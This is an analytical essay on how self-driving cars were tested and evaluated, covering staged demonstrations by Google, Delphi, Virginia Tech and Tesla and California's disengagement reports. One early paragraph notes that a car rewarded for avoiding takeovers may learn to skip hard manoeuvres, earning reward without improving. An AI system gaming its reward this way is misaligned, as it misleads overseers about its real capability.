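City driving gives a system much less to learn from. Suppose a car needs help once in 1,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, its crew would wait about 40 hours for each takeover, and the next might involve a different problem. Kendall and colleagues wrote that the training signal weakens as the car improves and takeovers become rarer. This is a problem because the car still has to learn to handle rare situations once it can stay in its lane.

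Nobody can let a car make the most important mistakes. The Twizy learned by repeatedly leaving its lane, but a car can't learn about children running into the road that way, and adding random variation to its steering near a crossing would be reckless. A careful safety driver rightly takes over before anything happens, but the system then gets only uncertain evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

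Even when a takeover reveals a mistake, the system may be unable to identify which decision caused it. If a car gets stuck in a junction, the mistake may have been entering it ten seconds earlier. In the Twizy's formula, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each step into the future, so one 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value. Kendall and colleagues mention this general problem of assigning credit. They also point out that a car rewarded for avoiding takeovers may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. It would then collect more reward without getting better at driving in a city.

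Someone then has to check that the new version is safe. The Twizy could drive its entire road in about a minute and a half, so the team could test it again almost immediately. For a city car, a rule of thumb is that being 95% confident that failures happen less than once in *N* miles takes about 3*N* miles without a failure. Templeton puts human drivers at one police-reported accident in about 500,000 miles, so showing that a car does at least as well would take about 1.5 million miles without such an accident. Those miles count fully only for the software version used to drive them, so a crew that changed the software every afternoon would keep losing its best evidence that the software was safe. Simulation reduces the number of road miles needed, but someone still has to run it before the new version goes out.

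Retraining can also spoil something the car already did well, as Pomerleau found with straight roads and curves. A city car that retrained itself after one bad encounter with cones might get worse at something nobody aboard thought to test.

In Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*, John Leonard, a robotics researcher at MIT, recalled No Hands Across America, a cross-country drive to San Diego more than 15 years earlier in which the car covered 98.2% of the distance without human intervention. On a 3,000-mile journey, the other 1.8% would be 54 miles. Leonard thought the unexpected moments in that 1.8% were still a key challenge, and that dealing with them would take something like common sense.

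### The rules on untested software

Under Britain's July 2015 code of practice, the Department for Transport's *The pathway to driverless cars*, vehicles had to complete in-house tests on closed roads or test tracks before being tested on public roads. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, this was meant to keep "untried or untested" technology off public roads. The code followed a government review which concluded that companies could already test on British roads if a test driver was present and took responsibility for the car. Belgium based its *Code of Practice for testing in Belgium* (2016) on the British text.

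The engineering body SAE International had issued similar guidance in March 2015. Its *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* presume that a prototype suitable for public roads has already passed laboratory tests, closed-course tests or both. They recommend introducing road tests in stages and also cover how companies should develop and release the software.

Rewriting a planner at a red light and then driving on would defeat the purpose of this guidance, because the new code would get its first test among people who hadn't agreed to take part. But it may not have broken a rule. The requirement Pinsent Masons describes applies to vehicles, so a company could argue that a car that had passed its track tests was still the same vehicle after someone changed one parameter. The documents were also guidance rather than statutes. Under the current British version, the UK government's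 *Code of practice: automated vehicle trialling*, whoever organises the trial is still responsible for safety.

The guidance came too late to influence the cases where changing the software during a drive would have been easiest. Google's engineers had finished their ten routes nearly five years earlier, and Levandowski's drive with Taylor was in 2011. Pomerleau had trained his networks on a suburban street and a highway around 1990. Kendall and colleagues worked after the guidance appeared, but on a private road, where they could use new weights immediately without endangering other traffic.

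### How much the lack of reports proves

Contrary to the popular picture, engineers probably didn't reprogram cars while riding in them on ordinary test drives in the mid-2010s. Most of the drivers weren't engineers, and the software operator's known duties didn't include coding. There were also many such drives, and if crews had regularly changed the code during them, a reporter who rode along or interviewed the drivers would probably have heard about it.

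For the small teams of 2007 to 2010, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence that nobody did this. Engineers rode in the cars, often with nobody else there to see what they did, and they had little reason to record something as minor as a changed parameter. Given the controls that Boss and Junior had, it would not be surprising if someone had pulled over, or let a colleague drive for a minute, and restarted a program with a different setting. That would be much less than rewriting the software in traffic, though a passenger might have described it that way.

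California's disengagement reports can't settle the question either, since an engineer could change a setting without causing a disengagement. The best evidence would be a drive log in which the software version or a parameter changes partway through. The companies hold the drive logs and have had little reason to publish them.

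## Rehearsed drives: Nevada 2012, two drives in 2015 and Tesla's 2016 video

Engineers can do much more to correct a self-driving car before a drive than during one. For a public demonstration, they can also choose the roads and the time of day, and practise until the car drives the route correctly. Google, the car-parts supplier Delphi, Virginia Tech and Tesla each did some of this for a well-publicised drive between 2012 and 2016. The person at the wheel still had to take over in every case, though Tesla's drivers did so in attempts that viewers never saw.

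### Google's licence test in Las Vegas

On 1 May 2012, two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles rode through Las Vegas in a self-driving Toyota Prius to help decide whether Google could test such cars in the state. Urmson was at the wheel, with Levandowski beside him. Bruce Breslow, who ran the department, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of testing and licensing, graded the car from the back seats, and it passed. The car "had to drive flawlessly", according to Popular Science's *Nevada Issues a Driver's License to Google's Self-Driving Car* (2012), which called it the first autonomous vehicle licensed to drive on the nation's roads "with no human intervention".

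A less flattering account appeared in 2014, after the magazine IEEE Spectrum obtained the examiners' log and related emails under freedom of information law. Harris reported in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* that Google had mapped the area in advance and picked the 14-mile route, which the department accepted. Google had also set limits on the roads and weather the car could encounter, and its engineers had to take control twice.

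One takeover happened where roadworks partly blocked the road. The car switched between self-driving and manual mode and braked to a halt, so Urmson took control. Wojcik also recorded that the car needed the driver's help with some turns. She didn't note the circumstances, so the cause of the other takeover is unknown.

Neither takeover made the car fail the test. For each kind of situation, the examiners recorded whether the car drove entirely by itself, needed some assistance or handed control over completely. They were also lenient about situations that the car never faced. Google had told them that roundabouts were particularly challenging and that its drivers took over at railway crossings without signals. "We can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle," Breslow wrote to colleagues, if the applicant says that the car can't do it yet. The test route didn't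 include a roundabout, although Business Insider's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Not Always So Hands Off* took the log to show that the car couldn't handle one. Google also assured Nevada in writing that its cars could use roundabouts safely, but the examiners had no chance to check this.

This was a reasonable way to grade a car that would have a safety driver. After another test in Carson City, the department gave the Prius a testing licence and number plates on 4 May. Popular Science presented the Las Vegas drive as a test of whether the car could drive without human intervention, but it was far too easy for that. The cars didn't operate in snow, ice or dense fog, all of which were very unlikely in Las Vegas in May.

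The best evidence of the car's ability came from unplanned events, which Google couldn't rehearse as it could the four-way stops on its chosen route. When a bicycle weaved in front of the car, it backed off before passing safely. It also correctly anticipated a pedestrian running across the street.

### Delphi's drive across the country

On 22 March 2015, Delphi sent a modified Audi SQ5 from near the Golden Gate Bridge to New York. The trip took nine days and covered about 3,400 miles in 15 states on a southern route. CarAdvice's *Delphi's autonomous Audi SQ5 completes trip from San Francisco to New York* lists overnight stops in eight cities, including Los Angeles, Dallas and Atlanta. Delphi had already tested the car in California and on the streets of Las Vegas, according to Vision Systems Design's *Delphi self-driving car begins coast-to-coast journey* (2015).

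Kathy Winter, who organised the drive, explained its route and hours in AUTO Connected Car News' *How Winter drives the Delphi self-driving connected car team*. The car kept mainly to highways because it needed a map to drive correctly in urban areas, and it drove only in daylight because Delphi didn't want the engineers to become drowsy.

Delphi's crew came closer than Google's crews to the popular picture of engineers at work in a moving car. Vehicle Service Pros' *Delphi autonomous car completes coast-to-coast journey* (2015) describes two teams of three engineers, with one person at the wheel and two in the back analysing sensor data. According to Winter, an engineer with a laptop sent information back to Delphi over a mobile connection, and the crew recorded every takeover in a spreadsheet. More of the crew followed in another car.

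Delphi announced that the car had spent 99 percent of the drive "in fully automated mode". People drove about 50 miles, or 1.5% of the distance, according to Autoblog's *Delphi thrilled with results from autonomous car's cross-country trip* (2015). Delphi said they took over only on highway ramps and in some construction zones where lane markings were missing or patchy. That list seems incomplete, because Durbin's *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip* (2015) describes one takeover in a construction zone and another when police had stopped on the right shoulder and the car didn't move into a busy left lane to avoid them.

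The 99% figure mainly reflects how much of the route was open highway, and doesn't show that the car was nearly ready to drive by itself. If two cars drove from San Francisco to New York and both needed help at every construction zone, the one that took a detour through 500 miles of empty desert would have the higher percentage, although it drove no better. The figure for No Hands Across America in 1995 was almost as high, at 98.2%, but that car only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brakes.

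The location of the 50 miles also matters. If Delphi's car regularly needed a person on the ramps on and off highways, it probably couldn't have completed even one day's drive alone.

Delphi's tests in California give a rough idea of how often its cars needed help. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported 405 disengagements in 16,662 miles there between October 2014 and November 2015, or about one every 41 miles. At that rate, the drive to New York would have had about 80. The real number may have been quite different, because the California miles may have included harder streets.

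### Did Delphi's engineers change the software on the way?

Jeff Owens, Delphi's chief technology officer, told Autoblog that the car "was scared of tractor trailers" and edged slightly to the left as it passed them. In June he told a congressional subcommittee that engineers had been able to "tweak the programming" to deal with trucks (Owens, 2015, *Written Testimony of Jeffrey J. Owens*). No other software change appears in Delphi's public accounts of the trip, and Owens didn't say when the engineers made this one.

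His testimony describes a different fault. He said the car stayed in the centre of its lane beside trucks instead of moving slightly away, and presented this as the problem the engineers had to fix. He may have misstated the problem or described the car after the change. If the car was already staying in the centre before it reached New York, the engineers must have changed the software during the trip.

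The timing of Owens's remarks makes this less likely. Just after the drive he still described the trucks as an interesting observation, and he expected Delphi to need "a couple weeks to digest all this". The engineers probably changed the software after studying the data. They had the people and the data connection, so they could also have changed it at one of the eight overnight stops, but that would still have been between drives. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone changed it while the car was moving.

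Owens also told the subcommittee that the vehicle had "performed flawlessly". A few lines later he said the vehicle still couldn't work out who has right of way at a four-way stop when another car nudges forward. A Delphi vice president repeated both statements to a Senate committee nine months later, in *Testimony of Glen W. De Vos*. He added that Delphi still had to train its cameras to recognise all kinds of lane markings. Much of his text is nearly identical to Owens's, so it is weak evidence of what Delphi had fixed by then.

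### Virginia Tech's empty highway

Virginia Tech's Transportation Institute controlled its demonstration on 19 October 2015 much more tightly. It used the Express Lanes of Interstate 95 in northern Virginia, which carry traffic one way in the morning and the other way in the afternoon. *Key test for self-driving cars* (Barakat, 2015) reported that the institute ran the test at midday, while the lanes were changing direction and had no other traffic.

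The institute also supplied the hazards. A modified Cadillac SRX carried Senator Mark Warner in a caravan, on a route that included a simulated work zone and traffic stop. The Cadillac slowed for the work zone and when the lead vehicle braked, and it changed lanes to make way for a police vehicle approaching with its sirens on. Warner later admitted to a brief "moment of terror" at the abrupt changes.

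During one lane change the car overshot to the far right side of the right-hand lane, so the driver grabbed the wheel. David Taylor, a technician at the institute, called the error slight and said that the demonstration had otherwise gone smoothly. Barakat doesn't give a cause. The team could choose the hazards, but this didn't guarantee that the car would steer accurately in response.

Barakat's report for the Associated Press gave the public a fairly honest account of this drive, including the empty lanes, the simulated hazards and the takeover. The institute's broader claims were less convincing. Its spokeswoman said the technology went beyond some other systems because it let drivers take their eyes off the road for extended periods, but a driver reading a phone during that lane change would have been slower to notice the car veering. Officials also believed that nobody had tested such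 advanced driverless technology on an actual highway before, although Delphi's car had crossed the country on highways that spring.

### Tesla's video

Tesla's October 2016 video lasts nearly four minutes and shows a car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. The opening text says that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and isn't doing anything. *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star and based on internal emails, says that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dictated this text. When Tesla released the video, Musk tweeted, "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

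Much of what is known about the preparation comes from Ashok Elluswamy, an Autopilot engineer who sat in the back seat during filming. By 2022 he was the director of Autopilot software. On 30 June that year, he testified under oath in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, who had crashed in 2018 while using Autopilot (*Videotaped Deposition of Ashok Elluswamy*, 2022). The testimony drew little attention until Reuters reported on it the following January.

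Elluswamy said the car used a three-dimensional map of a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023). Drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show that a Model X could park itself with nobody at the wheel, the car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. According to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, the team needed several attempts to get a run without human intervention. In 2021, former employees had anonymously given the New York Times a similar account of the map and the collision.

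Musk also allowed the team to write software for this particular drive. "Since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it," he wrote in an email that Carscoops quotes from Bloomberg's report. Hard-coding could mean, for example, telling the car to slow down at a certain point on the map instead of having it detect the stop sign there. Tesla would replace this code with general software in a later update for customers. The email doesn't show which parts of the drive the engineers hard-coded, if any.

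Tesla's report to California for 2016 gives an idea of how often the drivers took over. Its four test cars, all Model X, drove 550 miles in self-driving mode on public roads and had 182 disengagements, or about one every three miles. (Electrek's *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year* counted 168.) Stumpf (2023) reports in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* that 530 of those miles were in October and that 97% of the disengagements came just days before the video's release. In early 2017, Harris suspected in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Tesla was filming a promotional video on those days, and a source familiar with the programme told Electrek that most of the miles were for the demonstration videos.

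A car with this record could still produce a clean run. Suppose, for illustration, that the route was 10 miles long and that disengagements came at random, on average once every 3 miles. The chance of completing the route without one would be

e^(−10/3) ≈ 0.036,

or about one attempt in 28. Twenty-eight full attempts would take 280 miles, which is well within the 530 miles that the cars drove that month. The team could therefore have got its footage by repetition alone, without improving the software between attempts.

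Disengagements on a fixed route tend to happen at the same difficult places, so engineers can work on them before the next attempt. That work would make a clean run more likely but would not necessarily help the car on other streets. The disengagement rate may also make the cars look worse than they were, because Tesla drove 96% of the miles on three rainy days, according to Consumer Watchdog.

The final run shows that the car could drive this route with this map at least once. Viewers would have needed to know how many attempts had failed to judge how reliably it could do so. Google's ten 100-mile routes in 2009 and 2010 have the same limitation, because a crew that had to take over could start again. Such retakes are fairly safe only if someone is there to take over, and nobody could do that from the driver's seat on Google's 2015 ride through Austin.

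Tesla also told California that there had been "no emergencies, accidents or collisions", according to BloombergNEF. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Elluswamy's account of the fence, because Tesla's report to the state covered public roads and the fence was on Tesla's own property.

Elluswamy defended the video by saying that Tesla never meant it to show what customers could buy in 2016. He testified that it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system" (quoted in Carpenter, 2023, *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*). Musk's emails partly support this. He told staff that he would present the video as what the car "*will* be able to do", not what it could do on delivery.

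One successful drive on a mapped route is reasonable evidence that engineers could build a car to drive that route, but much weaker evidence that they could soon sell one that drives itself on any street. More than six years later, Tesla was still telling customers to be ready to take over at any moment. The defence also doesn't fit the video's opening text, which describes the car on screen in the present tense. The law did require a person in the driver's seat, but in the days before the video's release, the people in that seat took control about once every three miles.

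## California's first disengagement reports, 2014 to 2015

Tesla and Delphi could choose which drives to publicise, but for ordinary testing in California, the state's 2014 rules required companies with a testing permit to report each year how often self-driving had ended for safety reasons. Seven companies had to file by 1 January 2016, and the DMV published their reports on 12 January. *In California tests, self-driving cars still need human help* (Pritchard, 2016) reported that Google had lobbied against the requirement, arguing that people could misinterpret the data. Google's report covered 24 September 2014 to 30 November 2015 and was by far the most detailed of the seven. It is probably the best public record of how often a test car of the mid-2010s needed its safety driver.

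### Which disengagements counted

A test car switches between self-driving and manual control many times a day, for instance when it leaves the mapped area or when the crew stops for lunch, but California required reports of only two kinds of switch. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation that happens when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", or when safe operation "requires" the test driver to take "immediate manual control". A disengagement can therefore begin with either the car or the driver.

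Google wrote that it had many thousands of disengagements a year and that the vast majority were routine, so it left the routine ones out of its report. This was a fair reading of the rule, which covered a driver's takeover only if safe operation required it. But Google told its drivers to take over at any hint of danger, so its reading also excluded many takeovers they had made for safety. A takeover like Torcellini's for the utility truck, which the simulation suggested was unnecessary, would probably not have counted.

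The rule included no test for when safe operation "requires" a takeover. Each company had to judge for itself, usually afterward, so two companies could reach different totals from identical drives.

### Google's 341 disengagements

Google's cars drove 424,331 miles on California's public roads in this period, mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View. According to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016), the cars detected a failure 272 times and drivers took over 69 times for safe operation, with the great majority of these events on city streets.

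The software ran thousands of checks on itself every second. If one failed, the car used a distinctive sound and a visual signal to tell the driver to take control. Google listed the main triggers as a communication failure between the primary and backup systems (such as a broken wire), odd readings from the accelerometers or GPS, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. Many failure detections therefore concerned the condition of the car's own systems and had little to do with how well the software interpreted traffic.

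Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* explains why disengagements are often harmless. Modern software constantly runs diagnostic tests, and when one fails, other code usually handles the problem. During testing, it still makes sense to hand control to the driver and investigate afterwards. Google set its thresholds conservatively for this reason and wrote that its objective was "not to minimize disengages" but to gather data safely. If Google had made the checks twice as sensitive, it would have recorded more disengagements even though the car drove no worse.

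Google also sorted all 341 events by cause.

| Cause given by Google | Events |
|---|---|
| Perception discrepancy (the software misread or missed something around the car) | 119 |
| Software discrepancy | 80 |
| Unwanted manoeuvre by the car | 55 |
| Hardware discrepancy | 39 |
| Reckless behaviour by another road user | 23 |
| Weather | 13 |
| Wrong prediction of what another road user would do | 8 |
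| Construction zone | 3 |
| Emergency vehicle | 1 |

Perception was the largest problem, at about a third of the total. Wrong predictions were surprisingly rare, though the categories overlap, since a wrong prediction could easily lead to an unwanted manoeuvre. Google did not publish the individual scenarios. Pritchard's report mentions trouble seeing traffic lights, yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic laws. In *Google's Own Robot Car Disengagement Report Shows Need for Driver Behind Wheel*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog asked Google to release any video it had of the events, which would have let outsiders check the categories.

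The low number for construction zones is misleading. A car that hesitates at a row of cones, as Google's did on West Middlefield Road, is stuck but may not be in danger, so safe operation doesn't clearly require anyone to take over. Google could have left out any number of such cases and still followed the rule. California was counting threats to safety, but a car must also avoid getting stuck if it has to finish its trip with nobody aboard.

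### Replaying a takeover

Google used counterfactual simulation, as it had for the utility truck, to find out how much a takeover had mattered. Engineers loaded the car's recording into a simulator and let the software, instead of the human, drive on from the moment of the takeover. The simulator calculated how the car would have steered and braked and where it would have been at each instant. It also had to simulate the movements of everyone else on the road. If the car's outline touched another object, Google recorded a simulated contact. The simulator could also generate thousands of variations on the same event, which helped to show whether a near miss had depended on luck.

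When Google replayed the 69 safe-operation takeovers in simulation, 13 ended in a contact. Google still reported the other 56 because the replays showed behaviour, such as misreading a traffic light, that could have caused a contact in other circumstances.

The main weakness in reconstructing what would have happened if the software had kept driving is predicting how other road users would have moved. The recording is reliable up to the takeover. After that, it shows how people responded to the safety driver, who may have braked or swerved, so engineers can't just replay it. They need a model of what the others would have done, and that model belongs to the developer.

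Small changes in the model can alter the result, and nobody can check afterward which assumption was right. Suppose another car is one metre from the test car and drifting toward it at 0.8 metres per second when the safety driver swerves away, and that the software would have held its course. If the simulation has the other driver notice and correct after one second, the cars miss each other by 20 centimetres. If the correction comes after a second and a half, they touch, because the gap closes in 1.25 seconds.

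Google had an obvious interest in replays that ended without contact, and no outsider checked its model. It still reported 13 simulated contacts and attributed ten of them to its own car's behaviour. In two of those ten, the car would have hit a traffic cone. Pritchard excludes these two and counts 11 avoided accidents, eight of which would have been the Google car's fault.

In the remaining three cases, another driver made a dangerous move, and Google thought a human at the wheel could have avoided the contact. Google counted these cases too, which was the right standard because other drivers often make mistakes.

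The 2015 report counts 13 contacts but doesn't grade their severity, so they could include anything from a scraped bumper to a serious crash. Urmson said that none of the takeovers had been a case of "Holy cow, we just avoided a big wreck". Google's successor, Waymo, later graded the outcomes of its replays, as VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months* describes. It estimated how suddenly each vehicle's velocity would have changed and the direction of the force, then assigned a class from S0, for no expected injury, to S3, for possible critical injuries.

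### Miles per event

The cars had 341 reportable disengagements in 424,331 miles, or one about every 1,240 miles. An average American car travels about 12,000 miles a year, so at this rate its owner would have to take over about ten times a year. The 13 simulated contacts averaged one about every 32,600 miles, or about one every two and three-quarter years for the same owner.

With only 13 contacts, chance alone could have changed the second figure considerably. If contacts happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A count of 13 is then compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average of about 6.9 to 22.2, or one contact every 19,000 to 61,000 miles, roughly.

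The steady rate is itself doubtful. Google wrote that "From April 2015 to November 2015" its cars had driven more than 230,000 miles without a simulated contact. At one contact per 32,600 miles, that distance should have brought about seven, and the chance of having none would be

e^(−230,000/32,600) ≈ 0.0009,

or less than one in a thousand. Google picked out this stretch after seeing the data, which makes it look more remarkable than it was, but luck is still a poor explanation. The cars probably did improve during 2015, in which case the overall average understates how well they drove by the end.

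Google worded this claim badly, however. Its monthly table lists one simulated contact in April and two in November. The 230,000 miles fit the table only as the gap between the April and November contacts, since the cars drove about 237,000 miles from May to October and about 312,000 from the start of April to the end of November. A reader would naturally assume that the clean run was still going when the report ended, but there had just been two simulated contacts in a month of about 43,000 miles. Two events are too few to show that the software had got worse, but Google should have mentioned them next to the claim.

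Google also reported that the distance between failure detections had risen from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 in the last quarter of 2015. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015* quotes Urmson's comment to USA Today that "the numbers are going down". The failure rate did fall, but the 2015 figure covers only October and November and is based on 17 events. The figures also include only failures that the car itself detected, so a team could reduce the count sharply by fixing loose wires and oversensitive checks, without making the car any better at recognising pedestrians.

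Human drivers would have had roughly one police-reported accident in the distance Google's cars covered, based on Templeton's figure of one in about 500,000 miles. Without anyone to take over, Google's cars would have matched this only if all but one of the 13 simulated contacts were too minor to report. Some certainly were, including the two with cones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Pritchard that the rate of potential collisions was "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial". He added that comparing it with human driving was difficult because even the best data miss many minor collisions. The cars also did most of their testing in good weather, which should have helped them.

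### A response time of 0.84 seconds

Google's drivers took control an average of 0.84 seconds after the car alerted them, across all the events in which Google could measure the delay. A car going 25 miles per hour travels about nine metres in that time. Google's training presumably helped the drivers respond so quickly.

However, reaction times were measured from the alarm, and the car could sound an alarm only if it had detected a problem. Suppose the software mistakes a pedestrian at the kerb for a signpost. The wiring, GPS and steering all work correctly, so no check fails and the car drives on. The safety driver has to notice the pedestrian, notice that the car isn't slowing, conclude that it won't, and brake. Most of the delay comes before the driver moves, and there is no alarm from which to measure it.

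All 13 simulated contacts were in this second situation, among the 69 takeovers that drivers began themselves, so the 0.84-second figure doesn't measure the response to any of the errors that would have ended in a collision. It also leaves out errors that neither the software nor the driver noticed. Such an error would appear in Google's data as an accident or, if nothing was in the way, might not appear at all.

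A low average can also include a dangerously slow response. If 99 drivers responded in 0.75 seconds and one took ten seconds, the average would still be only 0.84 seconds. Volkswagen reported that the driver of a test Audi once took more than 12 minutes to take control. A company spokesman told Pritchard he believed this was a software glitch that hadn't affected public safety, and that it might be a false reading. Even so, a single case like this matters more than the average, because the safety of a test car depends on the driver's slowest responses.

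### The other companies

Google's results looked far better than any other company's. Collision Repair's *New regulations say driverless cars need a driver capable of taking control* gives the figures for Delphi, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz. The average distance between disengagements is the miles driven divided by the number of disengagements.

| Company | Miles | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
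|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,738 | 1,031 | 1.7 |

The five companies other than Google and Tesla, including Audi and the parts supplier Bosch, drove about 36,000 miles and reported more than 2,400 disengagements, or about one every 15 miles. Pritchard (2016), in *Questions and answers about new self-driving car safety data*, found Tesla's report the most puzzling because it listed no disengagements and no test miles. Tesla declined to explain, and Pritchard suggested that the company might have interpreted the requirement differently. Tesla's next report covered the days before its video.

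By these figures, Google's cars went about 80 times as far between disengagements as the other five companies' cars combined. Some of that lead was surely real, since Google had started road tests years earlier. But the ratio depends heavily on what each company chose to count. If Google had also reported a hypothetical 5,000 routine disengagements, its average would have fallen from 1,244 miles to about 80, only twice Delphi's. A company that interpreted "requires" broadly, and so reported more disengagements, could look dozens of times worse than Google even if its car was only somewhat worse.

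The companies also tested on different roads. Pritchard noted that a single rainy day could produce many more disengagements and that a company that began testing on San Francisco's hilly, hectic streets would probably report more. The blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* adds that many teams did much of their testing outside California, where the state's rule didn't apply, and that companies and individual drivers differed in how much doubt prompted a takeover.

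### Does the disengagement rate measure safety?

In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020), Zhao and colleagues argued that the trend in disengagements is not a suitable basis for claims about safety. One difficulty is that the count depends on both the car and its driver. Later studies of the California data found that humans began most of the takeovers, but in Google's first report the car began four out of every five. The meaning of the total can therefore change considerably between companies and years.

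Suppose two drivers each test the same car for 10,000 miles, and it needs each of them to intervene four times. The cautious driver takes control 40 times, including all four times it is necessary, while the relaxed driver takes control five times and misses one of the four. The relaxed driver's disengagement rate is eight times lower, but the missed intervention could lead to a crash. A company could also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before acting, which would make its tests more dangerous. A falling rate could also mean that drivers had begun to trust the car and were watching less carefully, as Templeton feared.

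A rate calculated from past drives also applies only to the roads where the cars drove. Urmson warned that Google's rate might rise as its cars entered more challenging environments and weather. The published figure could then get worse even if the software had improved. A company worried about its figure might keep to easy roads, where it would learn less.

Disengagement rates are a poor way to rank companies, but they are useful for comparing one company's results over time, ideally on similar streets and under the same reading of the rule. Waymo reported 635,868 miles in California for the 12 months to November 2016, again mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View. Harris counted 124 disengagements in that report, or one every 5,100 miles or so, compared with one every 1,240 miles in the earlier report. So large an improvement over that many miles in the same area probably reflects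 better software and hardware, even if some of it came from changes in drivers' habits. It doesn't establish how the cars would have driven without a safety driver.

People still use the rates to rank companies, and reporters later judged Uber's test cars by a similar measure. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (February 2026) compared Nuro's 646 miles per disengagement with 19,234 for Waymo and 60,682 for Zoox, and presented Nuro's figure as a warning about its planned robotaxis. By the same logic, Zoox's cars would be three times as good as Waymo's, though Zoox's rate is based on only 20 disengagements. Nuro's figure had also fallen from 2,044 miles the year before. The company should be asked about the drop, but it could reflect worse software, harder streets or more cautious drivers.

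California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the announcement accompanying these figures, warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out operations under deployment permits, which allow a company to go beyond testing, so the comparison covered only part of what the companies' cars did.

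### "Not quite ready yet"

Urmson called the first results encouraging but told Pritchard that the technology was "not quite ready yet", adding, "That's exactly why we test our vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals." Raj Rajkumar, who worked on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon, found Google's problem rate "impressively low" but still wanted a trained safety driver in the front seat.

John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel or brakes when the technology had handed control to the driver 272 times and drivers had felt compelled to intervene another 69 times. He also argued that the disengagements came from everyday situations. Bosch had cited failures to detect traffic lights and heavy pedestrian traffic, and Google's cars had disengaged 13 times because of the weather.

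Urmson and Simpson agreed that these cars needed a driver, but disagreed about whether California should require one in cars that companies would later offer to the public. In December 2015 the DMV had released draft rules that required a licensed driver in every self-driving car, at least for the time being. Google objected that once it judged its cars ready, a steering wheel and pedals would make them less safe, because people would intervene when they shouldn't.

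The reports support Simpson about the cars of 2015. Thirteen simulated contacts in 14 months is too many for a fleet with nobody at the wheel, even if most were minor. But the reports can't justify a lasting requirement, because Google was constantly replacing the software they describe. They also give little support to Google's objection. To show that human intervention made the cars less safe, Google would have needed cases in which a takeover caused or nearly caused a collision, and the rule didn't require it to report those. The replays covered only takeovers that had worked, simulating what would have happened without them.

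### What California requires now

On 28 April 2026, California approved new rules that abolished disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some of the rules took effect immediately and others in stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

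The DMV's explanation wrongly describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, which is why Google could leave out thousands of others. Some companies may have reported routine takeovers anyway, and the DMV may have been describing what it received. It had good reasons to replace the measure, but the overreporting came from how companies applied the rule.

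Companies must now report certain system failures, hard braking, crashes and miles driven, and the DMV receives operational data monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Police can also send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. According to Inside Global Tech, these notices start on 1 July 2026 and a company has 72 hours to respond.

The closest successor to a disengagement is a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is "degraded or inhibited". During tests with a safety driver, the company has to report such a failure only if the driver takes over in response.

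A broken sensor clearly qualifies under the new definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a car that misjudges a gap or fails to yield to a pedestrian while every part works as designed. A company could report this as degraded performance or decide that nothing had malfunctioned. The old rule clearly covered such a case if safety required the driver to act, and all 13 of Google's simulated contacts fell under that part of the rule. The new definition may therefore exclude some of the most informative takeovers along with the trivial ones.

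The braking reports will include only some of these cases. In February the DMV proposed to count braking that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second and exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. That braking rate is about half the acceleration of gravity, which is harder than people normally brake, and the speed-limit threshold excludes most residential streets. For a company applying to test without a driver, the adopted text counts braking events that happen in autonomous mode. A safety driver who brakes ends autonomous mode, so hard braking like Torcellini's for the utility truck would probably not count, and neither would a swerve.

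Such an application must also include a year's crash reports and system failures, with a full description of what caused the failures. For ordinary cars, the company must first complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver. Over that distance, Google's cars of 2014 and 2015 would have averaged about one and a half simulated contacts, with about a one-in-five chance of having none. Completing the minimum mileage can't by itself show that a car is ready, and the DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car doesn't pose an unreasonable risk.

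Companies must report immobilizations of cars with nobody aboard, in which the car stops and someone has to intervene to move it. A car stuck at a row of cones would probably count if a person had to come out and drive it away. With a safety driver at the wheel, the same hesitation might still go unreported, as it could have in 2015.

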